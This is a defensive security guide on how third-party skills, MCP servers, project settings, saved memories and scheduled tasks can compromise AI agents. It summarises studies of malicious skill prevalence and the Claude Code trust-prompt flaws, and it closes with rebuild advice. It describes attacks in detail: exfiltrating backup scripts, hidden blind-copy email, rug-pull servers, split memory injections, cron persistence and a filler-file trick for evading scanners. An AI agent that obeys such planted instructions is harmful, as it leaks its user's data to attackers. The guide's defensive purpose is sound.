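A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. When a task seems to call for the skill, the agent reads its main file, usually named `SKILL.md`, and runs any scripts with the agent's own permissions. Microsoft describes installing a skill as "basically installing privileged code". A skill normally has no account or token of its own, so if the agent can read a mailbox, every skill it loads can too.

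The harm from an add-on may come from its instructions and code together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations that requires the agent always to run a backup script at the end. The script uploads the finished file to an outside server. The instruction looks like a sensible precaution, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a reviewer has to read both the instruction and the script to notice the theft.

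In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 84% of the security problems in the malicious skills they studied were in `SKILL.md` files. One skill, named `email`, secretly sent an attacker a blind copy of every message.

### From publication to lasting control

In February 2026, Microsoft described a plausible scenario, rather than a specific incident, in which a malicious skill takes over an OpenClaw installation in five steps. The last column of the table below lists a permission the owner could withhold to stop each step.

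| Step | What happens | Permission to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | An attacker publishes a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and promotes it | Downloading skills from publishers the owner hasn't chosen |
| Installation | The user installs the skill, or the agent does so because it seems relevant | Writing to the skills folder from the agent's account |
| Access to saved state | The skill reads tokens and transcripts, or changes files that guide later runs | Reading token files, and writing to settings, instructions and task files |
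| Use of the agent's accounts | The attacker uses the tokens through each service's normal interface | Any scope the job doesn't need |
| Persistence | The attacker adds a scheduled task, a new OAuth consent or a permanently approved tool | Creating schedules, granting consent and approving tools |

The owner can't stop anyone from publishing a skill, so the first control only keeps it off her computer. The second control is the most useful for the consultant, because her three jobs don't need skills written by strangers. By the fourth step, the attack is hard to detect because the attacker's requests look like the agent's ordinary work.

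The last step matters because deleting the skill doesn't remove what it added. An agent may also be able to grant OAuth consent without any special permission. If it controls a browser where the consultant is signed in to her mail account, it can click "Allow" itself, so she should keep that browser out of the agent's session.

### How many public skills are malicious

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about one in 600 to about one in six. The highest comes from the security firm Bitdefender, which reported malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group. Another firm, Koi Security, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or about 12%.

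Three larger or better-documented studies found lower rates. One is *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security firm Snyk, who also released the scanner they used.

| Study | Sample | Method | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub, February 2026 | Automated scan, then manual review of some flagged skills | 76 (1.9%) |
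| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two other registries, January 2026 | Pattern search, test runs in containers, then review by two people | 157 (0.16%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 skills from ClawHub, April 2026 | Analysis of instructions and code, test runs, then manual review | 627 (0.95%) |

The studies cover different registries and dates, and all three counts are probably too low. Snyk's team didn't have time to review every flagged skill. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill for at most 60 seconds, then rechecked a tenth of the 4,130 they hadn't confirmed as malicious. Of the rechecked skills, 1.9% were attacks the tests had missed. If that rate holds for all 4,130, the tests missed about 80 malicious skills. Most of the other rechecked skills contained triggers that never activated during the tests, so the tests couldn't show what those skills would do.

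A few publishers account for most of the known malicious skills. Two were responsible for 88% of those that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. Of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026), 247 belonged to one campaign to steal cryptocurrency. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on what she searches for, and the average risk is a poor guide to any one choice.

Registries remove malicious skills, and by mid-July only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable on ClawHub. But people may install malicious skills before they are removed, and checks before publication are unreliable. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills across seven registries, including 262 in three registries that said they already ran security checks.

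ClawHub shows results from three scanners. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Two experienced reviewers then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner had flagged an estimated 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed human attention, and the worst had flagged 22%. These results show that a "pass" is weak evidence of safety, although needing attention is a broader category than malware and the sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly.

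An attacker can also design a skill to avoid the scanners. Unit 42 describes one that hid its malicious command at the start of a file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. The skill was still available in mid-May 2026, more than two months after ClawHub added scanning. Feedback from other users is little help, since 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment in June. Snyk's researchers warn that publishers can inflate download counts.

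### Servers that change after approval

The operator of a remote MCP server can change its code at any time, and the user's earlier approval still applies. With a local server, the user can read the code and keep the version she checked. *ETDI* (2025) calls it a "rug pull" when a provider makes an approved tool malicious. Agent programs typically don't check a tool's full definition again before each call, so the user may not be asked to approve the changed tool.

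*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed silently, for example with a rewritten description under the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's web address had moved to a different host under the same registry name. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the study couldn't use it to measure how often the tools changed.

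Most of these changes were probably harmless. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified or retired 54.6% of the tools it first recorded, which is normal for young software. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study that followed 19,099 servers for almost three months and found that only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten. Kraishan's rate is higher partly because it excludes servers with only one version. Across all 21,643 servers in the registry, the rate of silent changes is about 17%.

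Fixing a tool's version doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks in *ProbeID*. Seven began to give different responses although their version numbers hadn't changed. A local program can behave differently if, for example, an online service it relies on changes.

When a user approves a tool, ProbeID records the tool's answers to test requests, then repeats some of the tests later. This can reveal a tool that has begun to return false results, but not one that answers correctly while sending a copy of the data elsewhere. The narrow token that a remote server receives is therefore a more important protection than any test of its answers.

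### Approving and separating add-ons

Installing an add-on should require the same approval as installing any other program. The agent may suggest a skill, but a person should read it and copy it into a folder that the agent's account can't change. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) recommends skills with public source code, a known publisher and recent maintenance, and advises against any that request more permissions than their stated purpose requires.

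The owner should keep the exact files she reviewed, turn off automatic updates for the skill, and read the changes before accepting a new version. This delays security fixes as well as malicious changes, so it suits small add-ons better than the agent program, which needs fixes promptly.

Keeping the files doesn't help if the skill downloads instructions or data each time it runs. Unit 42 found a skill called `money-radar` that was presented as a financial adviser. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of products from its publisher's website, and its instructions required the agent to always use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change what users' agents recommended without changing the skill. An allowlist for outbound connections would have blocked the download unless the user had approved that site.

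Each add-on should also have its own permissions. A remote MCP server can have its own token, but two skills in the same agent can both use everything the agent has access to. To keep them apart, the owner has to run them in separate agents with different accounts. If the consultant wanted a skill for comparing business bank accounts, she could run it in a second virtual machine without access to her mail or invoices.

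### Project settings that took effect too early

A folder from someone else can change an agent's behaviour even if the user never installs an add-on. Claude Code reads settings from the project folder so that team members can share them. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in how it handled these settings.

The first flaw involved hooks, which are commands in a project's settings that run automatically. When the researchers opened a test project, Claude Code displayed a prompt to confirm that they trusted the folder, which said it might execute files "with your permission". After they clicked "Yes, proceed", a hook immediately started the calculator without another prompt. In Anthropic's account of what appear to be the same flaws, the hook instead ran before the trust prompt appeared.

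An attacker could exploit the second flaw without the user clicking anything. A project can list MCP servers for Claude Code to start, and another setting in the same project could approve them in advance. An attacker could therefore supply both the command and its approval. In the test, the command ran while the trust question was still on the screen.

The third flaw exposed the user's API key. A project could change the web address Claude Code sent its requests to, and Claude Code contacted that address before the user answered the trust question. Each request included the key. An attacker with the key could reach files that the user's colleagues had stored in the same Anthropic workspace. The service blocked downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers had Claude copy one, and they could download the copy.

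Anthropic fixed the flaws between August and December 2025. Project MCP servers and all network requests are now blocked until the user accepts the trust prompt. Anthropic says the same is true of hooks, but Donenfeld and Vanunu describe the fix for hooks mainly as a clearer warning.

The delay lets the user refuse, but a malicious hook can still run if the user accepts. If a client sends the consultant a project folder, she should look for commands in its `.claude` folder and `.mcp.json` file before she opens it with an agent. She could also open it first in a virtual machine that holds no tokens.

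Making the agent's settings read-only stops a hijacked model from loosening them, but it may also disable conveniences such as "don't ask again". The consultant can add the few rules she needs from her own account.

### How a saved memory keeps an attack alive

Many agents save notes about the user's preferences and earlier work, and the agent program gives these notes to the model in later sessions. If a prompt injection gets into a note, the attack can continue in those sessions. Anthropic warns of the same risk in instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, in shared work folders, and in the files where scheduled agents keep their progress.

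An attacker can also split an instruction across several notes. In IMDA's example, the attacker uses one note to instruct the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report, and another to instruct it to export any combined dataset to an external backup. Each note sounds reasonable, but together they make the agent send out the data the next time the user asks for a report.

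In the consultant's case, a forged invoice might list a new billing email address for a supplier, and the assistant might save it as a fact. A month later, the assistant could treat a fraudulent message from that address as genuine. By then the invoice is no longer in the model's context, and the saved note may look like something the consultant said.

The assistant's notes belong in a separate file from her read-only instructions, with each note's date and source. Microsoft advises owners to check saved instructions regularly for unexpected rules and newly trusted sources. Notes that look harmless individually can be harmful together, so she should question any note that names a destination for data, a payment account or a person to trust. Her three jobs need little memory, so the simplest protection is to turn memory off and put lasting facts in the file she controls.

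### Scheduled tasks

A scheduled task can repeat a mistake or an attack many times before anyone notices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined a skill for Moltbook, a website where agents post and read messages. The skill had the agent check every few hours, without supervision, for a new version of the skill's instructions and download it over the old one. They warn that Moltbook's operator could have used this to take control of its 1.5 million users' agents, but they don't report that this happened.

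Unit 42 reports that some malicious ClawHub skills posed as automatic updaters and created a task in cron, a standard scheduler on macOS and Linux. The task continued to contact the attacker's server after the user deleted the skill.

The agent should therefore not be able to create or change its own schedule. The consultant can set a scheduler under her own account to start the invoice job each weekday morning and stop it after ten minutes. She should also give the job an end date, such as the last day of the quarter, so that it stops unless she renews it. Token expiry won't stop the job, because the agent program can keep renewing its access. If the job reaches an action that needs approval, it should leave the action undone until she is there to approve it.

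### Rebuilding from a clean copy

If the assistant behaves strangely, the owner has to rebuild the whole environment, not just delete the latest add-on, because the add-on may have changed a schedule, a setting or a memory. IMDA notes that memory and connected services may need restoring too. The consultant therefore has to check her mailbox for new forwarding rules and her accounts for applications she didn't approve.

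Restoring a backup that includes the agent's tokens can bring the compromise back. Suppose an attacker copied the assistant's mail token on Monday, and on Friday the consultant restores a full backup from Sunday. The assistant works again because the restored token is still valid, but the attacker's copy is valid too. The attacker can therefore keep reading the mailbox from another computer, even if the rebuilt virtual machine is clean.

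A later backup can be worse because it may also contain the attacker's changes. Restoring a full copy of the configuration folder could bring back a malicious MCP server, a permanently approved tool, or a token the attacker planted so that the assistant saves its work to the attacker's account.

The consultant's snapshot of the clean virtual machine contains neither tokens nor an attacker's changes. Before restoring it, she should revoke the assistant's old access so that any stolen tokens stop working. She should then add back only the skills she has reviewed. She shouldn't restore the assistant's memory, because an attacker may have planted a note in it long before the first sign of trouble. If she has kept her instructions and supplier list in separate files, she loses little by starting with an empty memory.
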